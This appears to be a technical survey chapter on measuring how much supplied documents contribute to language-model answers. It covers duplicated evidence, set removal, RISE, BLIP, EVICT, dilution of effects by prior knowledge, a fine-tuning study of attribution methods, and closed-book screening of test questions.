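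Because of these surviving controls, two of the four models failed a validity check. Yuan and colleagues had decided before the experiment that, of the controls a model couldn't answer without the document, no more than 20% should survive covering. Qwen3-4B (11.6%) and Qwen2.5-VL (14.0%) passed. InternVL3 (20.4%) failed by a single answer, and GPT-6.1 Sol (28.4%) failed clearly. By their own rule, the masking results for these two models are not validated. However, if a fact remains visible or the model remembers it, the answer tends to survive both kinds of covering, which lowers the measured effect of copies. The failed checks therefore cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the existence of the effect.

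### Set removal, step by step

In the experiment, the annotations gave the location of every known copy. A tester with new documents has to find the copies, and Yuan and colleagues built an automatic method for this:

1. **Extract the fact.** Show a model the input unit under test, the question and the answer. Ask it to write the supporting fact as one sentence and to list the key numbers, names or phrases exactly as printed. For document A in the moon example, these might be "The Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres" and "3,475".
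2. **Find candidates.** Collect passages from pages that contain a key string, and from the ten pages that a keyword search ranks closest to the fact. The keyword search can catch a copy that writes the number differently.
3. **Verify each candidate.** Show the model one candidate at a time and ask whether it states the same claim by itself, with the same entity and values. The school handout should pass, while a page about a 3,475-kilometre railway should fail.
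4. **Remove the unit and all verified copies together**, then run the system again.

The first three steps only need a model that can read, so the method works on a black-box system. But it misses many copies. Recall, the share of pages with annotated copies that the method found, was 0.47. Precision, the share of accepted pages that really contained a copy, was 0.50. A reviewer then examined the apparent false alarms and found that 10 of 28 were real copies that the annotation had missed, which raised recall to 0.55 and precision to 0.68. Recall was still below the target of 0.70 that Yuan and colleagues had set. The candidate search reached 77% of the copy pages, so the verification step rejected many that the search had found.

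The ablation test worked better than these figures suggest because it only has to remove copies in the input, not every copy in a long document. The method found a copy for 21 of the 29 questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered correctly. For each of the three smaller models, removing the verified set closed about 78% of the gap between covering the official location and covering every annotated instance. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it closed 62%. Removing an equal amount of unrelated text along with the official location changed survival by less than 5 points.

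A cruder method removes every passage that contains a key string, without verification. The next table compares the two methods when each removes whole blocks of text.

| Text removed | Survival: Qwen2.5-VL | Survival: InternVL3 | Survival: Qwen3-4B | Extra blocks that were copies | Control answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official location only | 86.2% | 76.9% | 76.0% | – | – |
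| Plus verified copies | 37.9% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 60.6% | 3.3% |
| Plus every block with a key string | 20.7% | 19.2% | 8.0% | 27.5% | 9.5% |
| Every annotated instance | 24.1% | 23.1% | 20.0% | – | – |

String matching removed three times as much of the page, and nearly three quarters of the extra blocks weren't copies, so the smaller number of surviving answers makes it look more effective than it is. A figure such as "41%" can appear many times in a report with different meanings. Removing every passage that contains it may also remove a definition or a table heading that the model needs, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that the answer depended on the fact. The control questions had no annotated copies, yet 9.5% of their answers changed.

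String matching is still useful when the model gives the same answer after the tester removes every passage containing the key strings, because an overlooked verbatim copy is then unlikely to explain the answer. If the answer changes after string matching but not after verified removal, the tester should read the passages that only string matching removed. They may include a copy that the verifier rejected, or just context that the question requires.

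Neither method removes a fact that the model can work out from what is left. For example, if a page gives the Moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometres, the model can double it to get the diameter. Two models failed the validity check, and for each of them, two or three of the surviving control answers came from this kind of inference or counting. Set removal also doesn't affect the model's prior knowledge.

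### Crediting only what the other inputs lack

Instead of looking for copies, a tester can use a score that discounts them. RISE, from Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, credits an input only for information about the output that the other inputs don't supply. If $C_i$ is one input unit, $C_{\setminus i}$ is all the others and $\hat{T}$ is the model's output, the score is

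$$\mathrm{RISE}(C_i)=\frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j\Delta_j+\varepsilon},\qquad \Delta_i=I(C_i;\hat{T}\mid C_{\setminus i})$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning $C_i$ reduces uncertainty about the output once the other inputs are known. The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The measure is defined over varying inputs, so the tester has to estimate it from many prompts or generation steps.

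Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with directions to a café. Person A says to turn left after two blocks, B repeats the advice, and C gives a different route. The researchers want A to get the credit for the left turn and B to get almost none. But the formula gives both a score of zero, because neither adds anything to the other. Sengupta and colleagues prove this for exact duplicates. The result contradicts their claim that adding a redundant input leaves the scores of the original inputs unchanged. If A is alone and has a positive score, adding an exact copy of A reduces it to zero.

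In the three-document example, RISE therefore gives each document a score of zero, as leave-one-out does. These scores correctly measure what each document adds to the others. A developer using them to remove documents should delete one, recompute the scores, and delete another only if the remaining documents still score zero.

The experiments don't show that RISE has a clear advantage over ordinary removal. In one test on 30 examples with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, RISE and leave-one-out had identical results on both measures, including the standard deviations. Another test measured how much credit the methods misassigned when the input contained duplicates. RISE scored 0.50 and a removal-based method scored 0.73, where lower is better. A method based on the model's internal attention weights did best, at 0.29.

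### Searching for a small subset that is enough

BLIP avoids the problem of scoring copies by looking for a short part of the text that reproduces the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran developed it (*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, 2026) while working with journalists who use a model to extract officers' names from long police records and must check its output. They call a part of the text a verifiable provenance if the same model produces an equivalent answer from that part alone. The provenance is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

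BLIP first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It can add blocks from the top of the ranking until the model reproduces the answer, or use a binary search to find how many blocks the model needs. It then tries deleting sentences, starting from the end, and keeps each deletion that doesn't change the answer. A faster version deletes one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one when a deletion fails. Both versions repeat the pass until no more sentences can be deleted.

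On five sets of questions, the recommended version of BLIP returned 3–11% of the text, at 1.1 to 1.4 times the cost of answering the original question. The returned text always reproduces the answer, because BLIP keeps only subsets that do. When Lin and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to list the sentences behind its answers, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 74% of cases.

A minimal subset isn't always the smallest one. Lin and colleagues give an example with four sentences in which the first is enough alone, and so are the first three together, but the first two are not. BLIP can stop at the first three, because deleting any one of them changes the answer. Such cases seem to be rare. In every set they tested, at least 96% of tasks allowed BLIP to reach the smaller subset by deleting one sentence at a time.

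When the same evidence appears more than once, BLIP can show a reader where the answer could have come from, but it can't be relied on to find every source. In the moon example, it returns the relevant sentence from either document A or document B. If both sentences remain after the first stage, BLIP keeps the earlier one because it tries to delete later sentences first. The choice depends on the ranking and the order of the documents, not on which document the model used for its original answer.

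BLIP can also search for several subsets by repeatedly splitting the text in half and following the halves that reproduce the answer. Searching for up to five subsets instead of one raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question, and the search may not find them all. It could help with set removal because it finds copies by their effect on the model rather than by shared words. But the model can get the right answer from a subset for a bad reason. In one example from Lin and colleagues, the model reproduces a paper's publication year from an entry in its reference list that describes a different paper. A tester should therefore run the verification step on these subsets before treating them as copies.

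If the model gives the same answer with no text at all, the empty subset is a verifiable provenance under BLIP's definitions. It is also minimal, since it has no sentence to remove. The first stage always returns at least one block, but the second stage can delete everything. When only one sentence is left, it tests removing that too and returns nothing, because the answer stays the same.

An empty result correctly shows that the model didn't need the text, but it doesn't give a journalist a passage to check, even if the record states the answer plainly. The result can also depend on the prompt. If the prompt instructs the model to answer only from the text, the model may decline to answer when there is none, and BLIP will then keep the sentence. BLIP can also stop before it reaches the empty subset if some leftover text distracts the model. A tester should run the empty input first and report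 separately the questions the model answers without any text.

If the model already knows part of the answer, the returned evidence can be incomplete. In the earlier example of the film director's birthplace, suppose the model already knows who directed the film. BLIP can then drop the document that names her and return only the sentence with her birthplace. The model can still answer the question, but a reader who doesn't know who directed the film can't verify the answer from that sentence alone.

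### Withholding answers that survive masking

For the systems described so far, misreading an ablation leads to a wrong report. EVICT acts on the ablation result directly, withholding any answer that does not change when the cited evidence is covered.

To compare the two answers, EVICT divides the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and treats the answer as unchanged if the result is at least 0.7. "3,475 kilometres" and "3,475 km" share one of three distinct words, so the test would record a change even though they mean the same thing.

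The EVICT paper warns about duplicated evidence. It also advises against using the test on questions about charts, where answers that stay the same after masking are mostly correct.

Yuan and colleagues estimated that if Qwen2.5-VL had always cited the official location, EVICT would have withheld 86% of the model's correct answers when the input contained a copy of the evidence, and 16% when it didn't. The facts that a document repeats are often its main ones, such as a headline figure that appears in a chart, the text and the summary. So EVICT would tend to withhold the answers with the most support in the document.

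The test did badly with the model's own citations, even when there were no copies of the evidence. Qwen2.5-VL gave a usable location for 99 of 154 answers, and only 18% of these locations overlapped any instance of the fact. Covering the wrong part of the page usually leaves the answer unchanged, so EVICT would have withheld 69% of the correct control answers and 89% of those with copies. Yuan and colleagues draw no conclusion about deployed systems from this, since a model that locates its evidence more accurately could do much better.

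Covering every known instance along with the cited region reduced the share of correct answers withheld from 89% to 26% for questions with copies. A system could use set removal in the same way before deciding whether to withhold an answer, but it would still withhold correct answers that the model also knows from training.

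## How prior knowledge shrinks the measured effect of an input

Set removal works on copies because the tester can delete them. Prior knowledge is harder to handle because the tester can't delete it by editing the prompt or by telling the model to use only the supplied text.

Only someone with access to the weights can try unlearning, which means training a model further so that it loses its knowledge of a chosen subject. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied an unlearning method called CUT to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on four-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 42.9% to 24.9%, about what guessing would give. But its accuracy on a separate set of general computer security questions also fell, from 63% to 50%, and in a closely related model, further training reversed the unlearning. An ablation needs to remove one fact and leave everything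 else alone, which unlearning doesn't yet do.

### Every input scores zero

In the earlier example of three documents that each suffice for an answer worth 14 marks, leave-one-out gave each document 0 and the Shapley value gave each 4.67. The gap between the two scores was the clue that the documents could stand in for one another. Prior knowledge removes that clue. Suppose the model earns all 14 marks with no documents, and also with any selection of them. Then $U(I) = 14$ for every set $I$, including the empty one, and

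$$\phi_i = \text{average of }\big[U(I\cup\{i\})-U(I)\big] = \text{average of }(14-14) = 0$$

One of the rules that define the Shapley value gives the same result. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) calls it the "Null Document" rule, under which a document that never adds anything receives nothing. *Compositional RL* (2026) applies the rule to teams of models, where a model that never changes the outcome gets no credit. In the moon example, the astronomy page, the school handout and the article on tides all receive zero from both methods.

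Partial knowledge lowers the scores but doesn't reduce them to zero. Shapley values add up to $U(D) - U(\varnothing)$, so if a model can earn 10 of the 14 marks without the documents, the values of the three documents total the remaining 4, an average of 1.33 each.

Every score is zero only if the model stays right whatever it reads. Suppose a model knows the moon's diameter, but a page M with a wrong figure misleads it unless document A is also present. If A is added before M, neither changes the result. If M is added first, the model's answer becomes wrong, and adding A makes it right again. Averaged over the two orders, A's value is +½ and M's is −½. These sum to zero because the model is right with both documents and with neither, but A gets credit for preserving an answer the model already had.

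Assuming that $U(\varnothing) = 0$ saves a run, and it is reasonable for a summary, since there is nothing to summarize without documents. It is a serious mistake for a question the model can already answer, because whichever document is added first would then appear to raise the outcome from 0 to 1, whatever it contains. Documents A and B and the article on tides would each receive a third of the credit.

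### How known questions dilute an average

Testers usually report an average over many questions, and the model will know the answers to some of them. Let $K$ be the share of known questions, and let $a$ be the amount by which the input raises accuracy on the others. If the input makes no difference to the known questions, the pooled deletion effect is

$$\Delta = K\cdot 0 + (1-K)\,a = (1-K)\,a$$

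If the model already knows 60% of the answers ($K = 0.6$) and the document lets it answer 90% of the remaining questions ($a = 0.9$), the measured effect is $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$. The tester reports that removing the document lowers accuracy by 36 percentage points, although it lowers accuracy by 90 points on the questions the model can't answer alone. If a newer model knows 80% of the answers, the same document's effect falls to 18 points. A developer comparing the two models might conclude that the newer one makes less use of documents, even though it may use them just as well on the questions it can't answer alone.

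If removal also lowers accuracy on the known questions by $h$, the pooled effect becomes $(1-K)a + Kh$. Models sometimes follow a passage even when they know the answer, so a document with errors can make $h$ negative. With $K = 0.6$, $a = 0.3$ and $h = -0.2$, the two terms cancel and the document appears to have no effect.

A smaller effect takes more questions to detect. The number needed is proportional to the variance of the result divided by the square of the effect, so shrinking the effect from $a$ to $(1-K)a$ multiplies the number of questions by $1/(1-K)^2$ if the variance stays the same.

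| Share of questions the model knows | Pooled effect when $a = 0.9$ | Sample needed, relative to $K = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 6.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 100 |

The variance stays roughly the same when most of it comes from a judge's inconsistent scoring, which affects known and unknown questions alike. With right-or-wrong scoring, known questions tend to give the same result in both runs, so they add less noise. In the earlier paired test, removing a document lowered accuracy by 10 points and never corrected a wrong answer, and the test needed 71 questions. If the model already knows 60% of the answers, accuracy falls by only 4 points and the test needs about 188 questions, or 2.7 times as many. If random variation also flips 5% of all answers in each direction, the test needs 149 questions without prior knowledge and about 678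 with it, or four and a half times as many. The factor of 6.25 is therefore a cautious planning figure for small effects. Keeping only questions that the base model fails avoids the dilution but introduces other distortions.

### Planting knowledge on purpose

Comparing two models that differ only in whether they know a fact would show how prior knowledge affects attribution scores. The developers of most models don't publish their training data, so Trinh and colleagues at Aalto University in Finland made such pairs themselves. In a July 2026 study, they fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B), which means they trained each one further on a chosen collection of text, and ran the same attribution methods before and after.

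Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, contains the 1,987 cybersecurity questions from the benchmark that Li and colleagues built for measuring and unlearning hazardous knowledge. That benchmark came with two collections of text from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and documentation. One covers general computing, such as databases and operating systems, and was meant for knowledge that a model should keep. The other covers attack techniques and was meant for knowledge it should lose. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the general collection and held back the one on attacks. They then prepared an input for each question:

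1. Divide both collections into passages of 500 tokens (words or word fragments), with an overlap of 50.
2. Search each collection for the ten passages closest to the question and its correct answer.
3. Ask GPT-4o to score these for relevance from 0 to 10, and keep the best three from each collection.
4. Shuffle the six passages and ask GPT-4o to join them into one document, with markers showing where each began.

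Each question therefore has three planted passages, which the fine-tuned model saw in training, and three held-out passages, which it didn't. To check that the models had learned something, the researchers asked them the questions without any passages. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6% after fine-tuning, and Qwen3 8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

They tested ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM. TracLLM repeatedly splits the input in half and continues with the most promising parts. To score a part, it measures how much the answer's log-probability falls when that part is removed and how much it rises when that part is the only input. It doubles the fall, then uses the larger of the two values as the score.

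### Four ways to grade an attribution method

The **base-model context attribution score** (BCS) measures whether a method finds useful passages when the model hasn't had the extra training. Let $A_{\text{none}}$ and $A_{\text{full}}$ be the base model's accuracy with no passages and with all six. Let $A_{\text{top}}$ be its accuracy with only the $k$ highest-scoring passages, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ its accuracy with only the others. Then

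$$\text{Util}=\frac{A_{\text{top}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{RmI}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{BCS}=\sqrt{\text{Util}\times\text{RmI}}$$

Util measures sufficiency and RmI measures necessity. For Qwen3 32B, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a Util of 1.00, an RmI of 0.44 and a BCS of 0.66. These passages alone provided the full benefit of the input, but removing them eliminated less than half of that benefit, presumably because the other three passages overlapped with them.

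**Cross-model context attribution consistency** (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the six passages before and after fine-tuning. It uses rank-biased overlap, which looks at how many passages the two rankings share in their top one, top two and so on, and gives most weight to the top:

$$\text{CAC}=(1-\rho)\sum_{d\ge1}\rho^{\,d-1}\,\frac{\text{passages in both top-}d\text{ lists}}{d}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the value in most of the experiments, agreement on the first place alone carries half of the weight.

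The **attribution preservation score** (APS) combines these two measures with a harmonic mean, which is high only if both are high:

$$\text{APS}=\frac{2\times\text{BCS}\times\text{CAC}}{\text{BCS}+\text{CAC}}$$

**Source separation precision** (SSP) measures whether the scores can tell planted passages from held-out ones. It uses only the questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly with no passages and the base model does not:

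$$\text{SSP}=\frac{\text{passages with the correct source label}}{\text{all passages in the selected questions}}$$

Half of the passages are planted, so random labels would score 0.5.

### What changed after fine-tuning

| Method | CAC, Llama 3 8B | CAC, Qwen3 8B | CAC, Qwen3 32B | Scores after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | Fell |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | Fell |
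| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | Fell |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | Changed slightly |

The three methods whose scores fell all use the probability of the answer, which depends less on the passages when the model already knows the answer. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal representations of words. Its scores hardly changed, but its rankings changed about as much as the other methods' did.

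Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.32 on average, so an agreement of 0.34 means that some of these rankings were hardly more alike than random ones. But the planted knowledge may not have caused all of the change. ContextCite removes passages at random, and Yuan and colleagues found that its rankings can differ considerably between two runs on the same model. When all six scores are close to zero, a little noise can reorder them. Running each method twice on the base model, and once on a model fine-tuned on unrelated text, would show how much of the disagreement comes from noise and how much from fine-tuning in general.

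The BCS results need similar caution. For Llama 3 8B, every Util and RmI value reported for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM is a multiple of one eighth, allowing for rounding. We would expect this if the six passages had increased the number of correct answers by only eight. If so, different answers to one or two questions could change how the methods rank.

Source separation failed almost completely. The best SSP was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. Calculating SSP meant turning each score into a label, so a poorly chosen threshold could have hidden a real difference. Trinh and colleagues therefore also tried every possible threshold for the two smaller models, but the scores were still nearly useless for telling the sources apart.

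### A low score can be correct

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods give unfaithful scores when the model's weights already contain the information in a passage. Whether this is right depends on what the scores are meant to measure.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B got 46.2% of the questions wrong without passages, so adding them could raise its accuracy by at most 46.2 points. After fine-tuning, they could add at most 3.2 points. For Llama 3 8B, the maximum possible gain fell from 57.8 to 23.4 points. If a score is meant to predict the effect of removing a passage, it should fall after fine-tuning, and a method whose scores stayed the same would be wrong.

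Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced ContextCite for this purpose in 2024. They wrote that if a model makes a statement from what it learned in training, the method should not attribute the statement to any part of the input. In an appendix, they warned that a passage can therefore get a low score even when it supports the statement. They listed this as a potentially unintuitive behaviour, separately from the method's failure modes. The 2026 study cites their warning and measures how the scores change.

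Trinh and colleagues also set a different standard, which requires a method to give a high score to any passage whose knowledge contributes to a correct answer, even if the model's weights hold the same knowledge. They expect the ranking to stay the same after fine-tuning, so a low CAC counts against a method. By this standard, document A in the moon example should get a high score whether or not the model has learned the moon's diameter.

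No method based only on removal can meet that requirement, and the study's discussion largely accepts this. It describes text removal as ignoring prior knowledge "by design", and an attribution score as a property of the input and the model together. On TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite's scores for Llama 3 8B correlated at 0.97 with the effects of random removals. Trinh and colleagues don't regard such results as sufficient, because a measure based on removal can't detect what removal misses.

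They defend their standard by pointing to how people use the scores. Some systems discard low-scoring passages, and SelfCite uses attribution scores as rewards to train models to cite sources. A model trained this way could learn not to cite evidence for facts it already knows, although a reader would still want the citation.

The model's prior knowledge is a good reason not to read a low score as "irrelevant", but it doesn't show that the score is wrong. A score that must stay the same whatever the model knows no longer measures what caused that model's answer. It comes close to corroborative attribution, meaning whether the passage supports the answer, which a tester can check by reading the passage. Trinh and colleagues say they are studying contributive attribution, and they want future methods to measure separately what a passage contributes from the input and from the weights. Nobody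 has yet shown that scores from a black-box system can separate the two.

### Does the label show which source the model used?

The SSP result depends on treating the planted passages as knowledge from the weights and the held-out passages as evidence from the input. But these labels record only whether a passage was in the fine-tuning collection, not where the model got its answer. A model may have been trained on a planted passage, retained nothing from it, and taken the fact from the prompt. It may also have learned a fact in a held-out passage from some other text, just as a model that was never trained on the school handout can still give the moon's diameter.

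SSP makes this problem worse by including only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly with no passages. The model therefore needs none of the six passages, planted or held out, to answer them. If we score passages by whether the model answers correctly, and none of them misleads it, each has a leave-one-out score and a Shapley value of zero. Small differences in probability may remain, but we have no reason to expect them to match the labels. The design should therefore produce a result close to 0.5 even if the methods perfectly measure the effect of removing a passage. A fairer test would include questions that the model can answer only with the held-out passages.

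The rules for assigning labels also discard information. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counts as evidence from the input if it gets at least a sixth of the total positive score for its question. If prior knowledge cut all six scores by 99%, their shares and labels would stay the same. The rules for ContextCite and TracLLM take into account how well the model answers with no passages, but they also divide each score by the highest score for the question. A method that labelled every passage as coming from the weights would get exactly 0.5, so the overall figure can't distinguish it from random guessing. An earlier poster by Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*, split SSP into separate scores for the two labels, which would help to tell these cases apart.

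Many of the passages may not contain the answer. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, checked how well the collection on attack techniques matches the benchmark's questions. For 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, a long word from the correct answer appeared somewhere in the collection. The researchers read five of these matches, and only one reflected shared knowledge. In another, the answer was about a special character in a password, and the matching text only contained the word "specially". *SHRED* estimated that the collection teaches the answers to about 10–15% of the questions. Five matches are too few to estimate this reliably, since one in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. Still, GPT-4o kept the three best passages for each question however low their scores were, so a passage could be labelled as a source even if it contained nothing useful.

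The planted collection may not explain the large gains from fine-tuning. It came from searches for terms such as "data structures" and "web development", yet after training on it, Qwen3 8B correctly answered almost every question about hacking. One question that *SHRED* examined asks for the exact output of a C program, which general text about computing would not teach. The formula that selects questions for SSP describes the questions and correct answers as "drawn from" the training data. If the fine-tuning did include them, the model may have memorized the answers and learned little from the planted passages.

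We also can't assume that the held-out passages were new to the models. They came from public GitHub pages that may have been in the original training data for Llama and Qwen. Before any fine-tuning, the two smaller base models scored 42.2% and 53.8%, well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't have the answer, they could already answer about 23% and 38% of the questions.

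Trinh and colleagues answer part of this objection by excluding questions that the base model got right. The fine-tuning then probably supplied the missing answer, but a model can fail a difficult question about a passage it has already read. They say they chose fine-tuning to control what the models acquired, because they could not see or choose the original training data of public models. They recommend repeating the experiment with other fine-tuning methods and settings. They acknowledge that their evaluation needs access to the weights, but say researchers can use it to choose a good attribution method, which others can then apply without repeating the evaluation.

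Another way to obtain labels is to make only one source available. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, built pairs of examples in which the model must take a fact either from the input or from memory. They first test the model's knowledge extensively, so that a fact meant to come from the input isn't also in the weights. The resulting labels are better evidence of an answer's source than membership in a training collection is. But they cover only cases with a single possible source, and a method that classifies those cases correctly could still fail when the input and the weights both contain the answer.

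## Selecting questions the base model cannot answer

An ablation test is much easier to interpret when the model doesn't already know the answer. To find suitable questions, the tester puts each one to the base model in a closed-book test and keeps only those it fails. We call this screening. A careful version has six steps:

1. List every model in the system that could supply an answer.
2. Ask each of them every question with no documents, tools, stored memories or messages from other agents.
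3. Repeat each question several times, in more than one wording.
4. Record whether each reply is correct, wrong or a refusal to answer.
5. Keep a question only if no model answers it correctly more often than a limit chosen in advance, which is often zero.
6. Ask the kept questions again with no input, and use the new replies as the baseline for the ablation test.

### Which models to test

If any model in a system can answer a question from memory, it can pass the answer to the others, so the tester needs to screen the questions with every model. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested eleven models on 1,186 chemistry questions without giving them any documents. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 25% and GPT-5 answered 45%. If a system contains both models but the tester screens only with Llama, about 888 questions pass the screen,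 and GPT-5 can answer at least 237 of these from memory.

All eleven models failed the same 356 questions, or 30% of the set. If the models' knowledge had been independent, all eleven would have failed only about 7. Their knowledge evidently overlaps, so adding another model to the screen removes fewer questions than it would if their knowledge were independent. The strongest model, GPT-5, still can't replace the full group, because it failed about 651 questions and at least one other model answered 295 of those.

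Benchmark designers often settle for a majority vote among several models. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests systems on 1,604 questions about 24 long case files from invented criminal, medical and financial investigations. Three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) first attempted every question without the case files. The filter removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly, leaving 1,414.

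A computer program generated the facts of each case, so the three models are unlikely to have known them. They probably guessed many of the 190 answers from the wording of the question or from a list of options. If each model guesses correctly with probability $g$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are right is

$$3g^2(1-g)+g^3 = 3g^2-2g^3$$

With four options and random guessing, $g$ is 0.25 and the filter would remove 15.6% of the questions. A $g$ of about 0.21 would account for the 11.8%. The comparison is rough because RECON also has questions that ask for a number, an ordering or a written answer, but it shows that guessing alone could produce a percentage of about this size.

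By the same calculation, at $g = 0.25$ exactly one of the three models would answer correctly on 42% of the questions, and the majority vote would keep all of these. The main experiments also included models that took no part in the filter, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had the highest accuracy of any system that read the case files as text, but this was only 22.4%, low enough for a few lucky guesses to matter. A majority vote is a reasonable way to build one set of questions for many systems, but someone testing a single system should remove every question that any of its models can answer.

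The tester may not know which models a commercial product contains. In that case, the best option is to screen questions using the whole product, with search turned off and stored memories cleared. If the product doesn't allow this, the tester can query the provider's base model directly, but should report the screen as approximate.

### Whether the model may decline to answer

The instructions in a closed-book test can change the result completely. *From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system in which GPT-5 mini writes answers from passages that publishers supply. To find out how much the model could answer from memory, the researchers withheld all the passages and tried two prompts. The first was the system's normal prompt, which told the model to use only the supplied context. The second asked it to answer from its own knowledge.

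| Question set | Questions | Context only, none supplied | Own knowledge | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOONG level 1: single figures from company filings | 50 | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| LOONG level 2: comparisons between companies | 50 | 0% | 6% | 63% |
| KILT-HotpotQA: two-step Wikipedia questions | 100 | 0% | 67% | 86% |
| BrowseComp+: puzzles with many clues | 100 | 0% | 0% | 79% |

The zeros in the first column of results show that the model followed its instructions, not that it lacked the answers. A tester who screened questions with this prompt would conclude that the model knew none of the answers to the 100 Wikipedia questions, although it could answer 67 of them.

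The size of the deletion effect also depends on the prompt. Removing every passage lowers accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 86% to 0 with the first prompt, but only to 67% with the second. The 19-point drop measures how much the passages add to what the model can produce by itself, while the 86-point drop reflects the system following the instruction to decline when its search returns nothing.

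Telling a model to ignore its memory may work when the context is empty but fail when the context contains related text. The full system had the same instruction, yet it correctly answered 8 of the 100 Wikipedia questions although no retrieved passage contained the answer. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model answered these from memory. An ablation that leaves some passages in place could therefore prompt the model to use prior knowledge that a closed-book test with the same instruction did not reveal.

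The second prompt also has a weakness, because it tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer, although Chen and colleagues describe it as an instruction to always guess. Most of the LOONG level 2 questions ask which of several named companies has the highest or lowest value of some figure. These questions name at most nine companies, so a random choice would be right at least 11% of the time. The model answered three of the 50 questions correctly (6%), which suggests that it usually declined to answer.

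When the full system answered the same questions, 17 of its correct answers came after a search that missed some of the necessary evidence. For five of these, the retrieved text didn't mention the winning company. Chen and colleagues attribute these answers to guessing among a few candidates or to luck. A screen that lets the model decline to answer would have passed nearly all the questions without showing the tester that some could be answered correctly in this way.

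A prompt that requires a specific answer is therefore safer for deciding which questions to keep. It will remove a few questions because of lucky guesses, but this loss is small for open-ended questions. A second prompt that allows the model to decline is still useful, because the difference between the two results shows how many questions the model can answer but declines when given the option.

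A model may fail to give an answer it knows if the question refers to a report without naming it, as may have happened in the study by Yuan and colleagues. The closed-book prompt should therefore include the source's title, author and date if the model will be able to see or infer them in the main test.

Different phrasings can also produce different answers. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, ask each closed-book question with three prompts: a basic one, one that explicitly asks for an answer from memory, and one that asks for a best guess. Their method replaces an answer from a document with the remembered one only if several conditions hold, including an average agreement of at least 0.67 between pairs of replies. If each pair is scored only as "same" or "different", all three replies must match, since two matching replies out of three give an average of 0.33. Screening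 needs a more sensitive rule that excludes a question if any of the three prompts produces the right answer, because the model then has at least some access to it.

The closed-book test should allow the model as much reasoning as the main test. In the study by Astaraki and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote an average of 1,565 tokens per chemistry question without documents, while GPT-4o wrote 9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 39.8% correctly with extended reasoning and 37.5% without it, a difference of about 27 questions. Some replies, particularly from GLM 4.6, reached the reasoning limit before giving a final answer. A tester should rerun such questions with a higher limit, because otherwise it would look as if the model didn't know the answer.

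### Grading the closed-book answers

A grader that is too strict will classify known questions as unknown. The chemistry study used GPT-5 mini as a judge and told it to accept synonyms, molecular formulas and systematic chemical names as equivalent. With exact matching, a model that knew a compound by another name would have appeared not to know it. A grader that is too lenient removes questions the model can't answer. This makes the test smaller but doesn't leave known questions in it, so it is safer to accept a doubtful answer and drop the question.

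Selecting questions is harder when sources disagree about the answer. One of the company filings that Chen and colleagues used gives a loss per share of $0.12, while web pages give $30.92 for the same company because the number of shares later changed. A model that had memorised the second figure would fail the closed-book test. The tester would record that it didn't know the answer, even though the memorised figure could still affect its response when it was given the document.

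The screening record should separate wrong answers from refusals. If a model gives the same wrong answer in eight out of ten attempts, it probably holds a mistaken or outdated belief. If it gives eight different wrong answers, it is probably guessing. Both questions pass the screen, but the first tests whether a document can override a belief, while the second tests whether it can supply a missing fact. A tester who wants to study only missing facts should remove the questions with consistent wrong answers.

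### How many attempts

A single failed attempt doesn't show that a model can't answer, because most systems choose their words partly at random. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the question passes $k$ attempts with probability

$$P(\text{no correct answer in } k \text{ attempts}) = (1-p)^k$$

| Chance of a correct answer, $p$ | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
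|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

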